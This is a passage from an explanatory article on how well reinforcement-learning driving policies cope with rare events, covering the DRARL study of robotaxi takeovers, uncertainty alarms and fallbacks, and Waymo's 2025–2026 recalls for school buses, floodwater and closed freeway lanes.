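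*DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an average of 47,000 kilometres per disengagement for autonomous vehicles in the United States. A disengagement is when the human safety driver takes over. A car that matched this average would have about a 1 per cent chance of a disengagement in a 500-kilometre trial. A trial that short with no interventions would show that the policy runs on the hardware and copes with ordinary traffic at that site, but it would show very little about edge cases.

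The number of interventions also needs interpreting, because a safety driver may take over when the policy makes a mistake, when the perception system misses something, or for no particular reason. Zhou and colleagues developed a way to separate these cases and train the policy further on its mistakes.

### Robotaxi takeovers as training material

Zhou and colleagues analysed 2,843 disengagements that robotaxis recorded in Beijing and Guangzhou. Their method, disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning (DRARL), assumes that a policy tends to fail in out-of-distribution states, in which another road user does something that was rare in the policy's training.

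To find such states, the method trains a prediction network on the traffic from the policy's own training. For each nearby road user, the network generates 1,000 possible positions one second later, and the method fits a probability distribution to them. If the road user's actual position has a probability below 0.01 per cent, the movement counts as out of distribution.

Suppose cyclists in the training data nearly always slowed down when a car approached a junction. The method's predictions for where the next cyclist will be in one second then cluster about two metres ahead. If this cyclist speeds up and is five metres ahead by then, the method marks that moment as when the reason for the takeover began. If every road user stays within the predicted range until the safety driver intervenes, the method treats the takeover as casual and discards it.

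The policy then practises in a simulated version of the scene. In some runs, the cyclist repeats the recorded dash across the junction. In others, the cyclist follows the recording only until the dash would have begun, then reacts to the car in a more ordinary way. The mix is meant to teach the policy to respond to the dash without braking for every cyclist. When Zhou and colleagues started the practice at the moment of takeover instead, the policy barely improved, because it had usually made its mistake before that.

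The DRARL study rebuilt two types of case in the CARLA simulator, with 100 cases of each: a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across a junction, and an overtaking vehicle cutting in sharply. It trained policies on fewer than 5 per cent of each type and tested them on the full set. The first row of the table shows a policy trained on exact replays of the recordings. The second shows a policy trained in DRARL's simulated scenes, but with the start of the reason for the disengagement picked at random.

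| Training | Rushing: collided | Rushing: got stuck | Rushing: passed | Cut-in: collided | Cut-in: got stuck | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recordings | 45% | 0% | 55% | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| Random start | 12% | 39% | 49% | 35% | 15% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 18% | 82% | 6% | 13% | 81% |

The improvement is large for so few training examples. It suggests that developers can learn from a handful of takeovers, provided they find when the trouble began. With only about 100 cases, however, zero collisions is compatible with a true collision rate of 3 per cent. A car that gets stuck in one case out of six would also be a serious nuisance on a busy street.

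The test cases were also new scenes of a type the policy had just practised, so the result supports only the weak form of the robustness claim. The cases came from robotaxis, but no robotaxi drove with the improved policy. The software that the safety drivers had overridden was also different from the original policy, which Zhou and colleagues had trained themselves in CARLA.

### Could the car notice in time?

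DRARL calculates its score after the event. In principle, a car could do so while driving and slow down when a movement looked unfamiliar, but the measured error rates suggest this would be difficult. When Zhou and colleagues tested the method on 2,400 frames of normal driving, it wrongly flagged 7.5 per cent of them as unusual. At that rate, a car that checked every half second would get a false alarm about every seven seconds.

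When the researchers ignored everything more than 20 metres away, the errors fell to seven frames, or about one false alarm every three minutes. But a car at 50 kilometres an hour needs about 21 metres to stop, so an alarm limited to 20 metres would come too late for many hazards. The researchers also give examples of dangerous movements the method caught, but they don't measure how many it misses.

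Missed detections are a worse problem for this kind of alarm. In another test, Zhou and colleagues placed rubbish in a simulated car's path to represent an obstacle that the perception system had missed. A second planner that could recognise the rubbish acted as the safety driver and stopped the car. In 94.7 per cent of these frames, the method found nothing unusual about the other road users. This was the right result for sorting takeovers, because the policy was not at fault. But an alarm based on the method would have stayed silent while the car drove into the rubbish, because a score based on a list of objects can't show that one is missing from the list.

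Another way to detect unfamiliar input is to train several networks to make the same prediction and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five networks predict the return from driving on. At an ordinary junction they predict 5.0, 5.1, 4.9, 5.0 and 5.0, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. Beside an overturned lorry they predict 5, 1, −6, 4 and −9, with a standard deviation of about 5.5. The car could switch to a fallback whenever the standard deviation exceeded, say, 1. As with SAGE-RL's fear signal, the danger is confident error, because networks trained on the same data can all make the same mistake.

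Uddin, Raza and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Policy Transfer for Safety-Aware End-to-End Driving with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used disagreement of this kind to train a policy in CARLA. When the networks disagreed, the training method made the policy's choice of action less random. The researchers associate this with cautious driving, but less randomness only makes the car keep more closely to its preferred action, which might be to drive on. (Their reward also favours well-observed situations, which encourages caution more directly.)

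When Uddin and colleagues removed the group of networks, collisions rose from 0.006 to 0.009 per kilometre, or from about one in 167 kilometres to one in 111. The reduction from using the networks is worthwhile if it holds up in longer tests. But the finished policy runs without the extra networks to save computing time, so a car using it would get no warning from their disagreement when it met something strange. The researchers leave transfer to real vehicles for future work.

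### Rules, remote helpers and stopping

An alarm is useful only if the car can respond with a better action. It could switch to hand-written rules. The PDM+PPO hybrid does the reverse, using rules first and the RL policy only when the rules find no acceptable plan. Waymo runs a permanent check beside its main driving system. Thirumalai describes it as a separate AI-based layer that compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic law, and acts as a backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Such a check depends on what the car has recognised, so a path into a closed lane would pass if no onboard system had identified the closure.

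The car can also ask a remote operator for help in difficult or uncertain situations. US senator Ed Markey (2026) investigated autonomous vehicle companies and told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the country's road safety regulator, that their policies, standards and qualifications for these operators varied widely. Remote help also takes time. If an operator needed five seconds to understand a scene, a car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 70 metres before getting an answer. That delay is acceptable if the car is already waiting beside a confusing row of cones, but help would come too late if a pedestrian stepped out from behind a truck.

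A stopped car can be a hazard, even when stopping seems the safest choice because neither rules nor a remote operator can help. Suppose a robotaxi stops in a freeway lane just beyond the crest of a hill, and the driver behind is travelling at 105 kilometres an hour. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 105 metres to stop. If the robotaxi comes into view only 80 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, the car will hit it at about 67 kilometres an hour.

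A stationary car can also keep an ambulance from reaching a patient. On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless systems about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency services. It had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, flashing lights and traffic cones. NHTSA named no company in the letter, but the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) that first responders have had to move Waymo vehicles by hand during emergencies.

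In the same letter, NHTSA insisted that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Such scenes can be rare for a single car but common across a fleet. If each car came across an active emergency scene once in two years, a fleet of 3,900 would meet more than five a day. NHTSA's position is reasonable for developers that run thousands of cars, because they can't call an event unforeseeable if it happens to one of their cars every few hours.

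No single fallback suits all of these situations. A car should stop before floodwater, stay stopped for a school bus, and get out of an ambulance's way. To choose correctly, it has to understand a good deal about a situation it has just identified as unfamiliar. An opinion article in Streetsblog USA proposes that developers be required to demonstrate what their vehicles do in such cases, including when the system's confidence drops, and that regulators know exactly what a remote helper can authorise. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* announced that the agency has begun developing performance standards for automated vehicles, which may soon provide a place for such tests.

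### Five recalls of the same fleet

Waymo's recalls provide unusually detailed evidence of what goes wrong on real roads. US manufacturers must describe each defect in a report to NHTSA, so the accounts are Waymo's own. The first three recalls in the table come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Reports* 25E084 on school buses (2025), 26E026 on flooded roads (2026), and 26E035 on construction zones (2026). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) covers the two from November 2026.

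| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Over 3,000 | Stopped for a school bus, then set off before its lights or stop arm had been switched off or withdrawn | Software update |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for floodwater on faster roads | Limits on where and when cars operate, with a final fix to follow |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones at speed | Software update and operating changes |
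| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes and kept driving | Limits on operation, then a halt to freeway service |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for an officer's hand signal | Software update |

The flood recall followed an incident on 20 April, when an empty robotaxi came to impassable water on a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected that the water might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed. The failure was therefore in its response rather than its perception, as with the Alpamayo models. On the same day, Waymo restricted driving at times and places with a raised flood risk. This is a sensible way to protect passengers, but it doesn't make the cars any better at handling floods.

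The construction-zone recall covers 13 dated events. Six cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs in April, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction in May. Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its system gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first fault resembles the effect of a badly weighted reward, but hand-written priorities could also cause it.

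Twelve of the 13 events happened on two days. Different human drivers tend to make different mistakes, but every car in a fleet may run the same software, so if one car mishandles a closure, the next can too. This matters for the statistics because the rule of three assumes independent trials, but it matters more to a road crew, who could have several cars drive into their work site in one night.

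Waymo finished updating the software by the end of June. Between 1 October and 6 November, however, another eight robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes, according to Tiền Phong. Waymo tightened its operating limits on 6 November, but three more cars entered a construction area on 9 November. California's motor vehicle department then called the robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" and barred them from the state's freeways, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*. Waymo also suspended freeway service elsewhere in the country. The company reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven events.

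Waymo's problems with school buses followed a similar course. NHTSA opened its investigation after a robotaxi came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Waymo said it had updated every affected vehicle by November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened a review of whether that remedy had worked, because most of the violations had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both statements can be true if later updates fixed what the first one did not.

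The closed lanes and the school buses matter even for the weak form of the robustness claim. Waymo's engineers knew about both types of event and had changed the software to handle them, but new examples still caused failures.

### Fewer crashes and repeated failures

Waymo's robotaxis were involved in 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers, according to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research organisation, cited by Streetsblog USA. The article adds that crash statistics don't capture problems such as blocking emergency responders or passing a school bus.

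The crash statistics and the individual incidents are compatible. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 police-reportable crashes over the same distance in which the robotaxis had 32. The eleven closed-lane events from the autumn would add nothing to the robotaxis' total, because none led to a crash. The collision at the officer's junction would raise it to 33 at most, which is still 67 per cent fewer than the human drivers' total. Crash counts also don't measure how severe each crash was.

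Recall counts can make the cars look less robust than they are. Waymo's cars cover millions of miles a week, so 24 entries into closed lanes and construction zones in about seven months is a small number per mile. A fairer measure would be the share of closed lanes that the cars handled correctly. Calculating it requires the number of closed lanes they encountered, which neither the crash comparison nor the recalls include.

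Serious cases also need individual investigation, whatever the average. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are examining a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica.

### How much of this is reinforcement learning?

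Waymo uses RL, but Thirumalai describes it as one of many techniques and lists it among those used in the layer that checks proposed paths. He also argues that RL needs a closed-loop simulator in which traffic reacts to the car, and that such a simulator can reveal rare events before the cars encounter them on the road.

The rest of the system includes laser scanners, radar, detailed maps and large models trained on driving data. A separate program that Waymo calls the Critic looks for bad driving in simulation and on the road. Models that combine vision and language help interpret unusual scenes. Thirumalai gives the example of a police officer using hand signals at a collision.

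Because a robotaxi has so many parts, neither its low crash rate nor its failures can be attributed to RL alone. Robotaxis may crash less often than human drivers because laser scanners detect pedestrians sooner, the software doesn't get drunk or sleepy, or Waymo keeps its cars off roads that might flood. A car may enter a closed lane because the perception system misread the cones, an engineer gave another hazard too much priority, or a trained policy learned the wrong response.

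Waymo could measure RL's contribution more directly. It has a closed-loop simulator and recordings of the cars approaching the closed lanes, the floodwater and the hidden officer. It could simulate many variations of those approaches and compare how its software performs with the RL-trained parts and with the same parts trained only by imitation. If the RL version stopped correctly more often, without also stopping more often on open roads, that would be good evidence that RL helps with these events.
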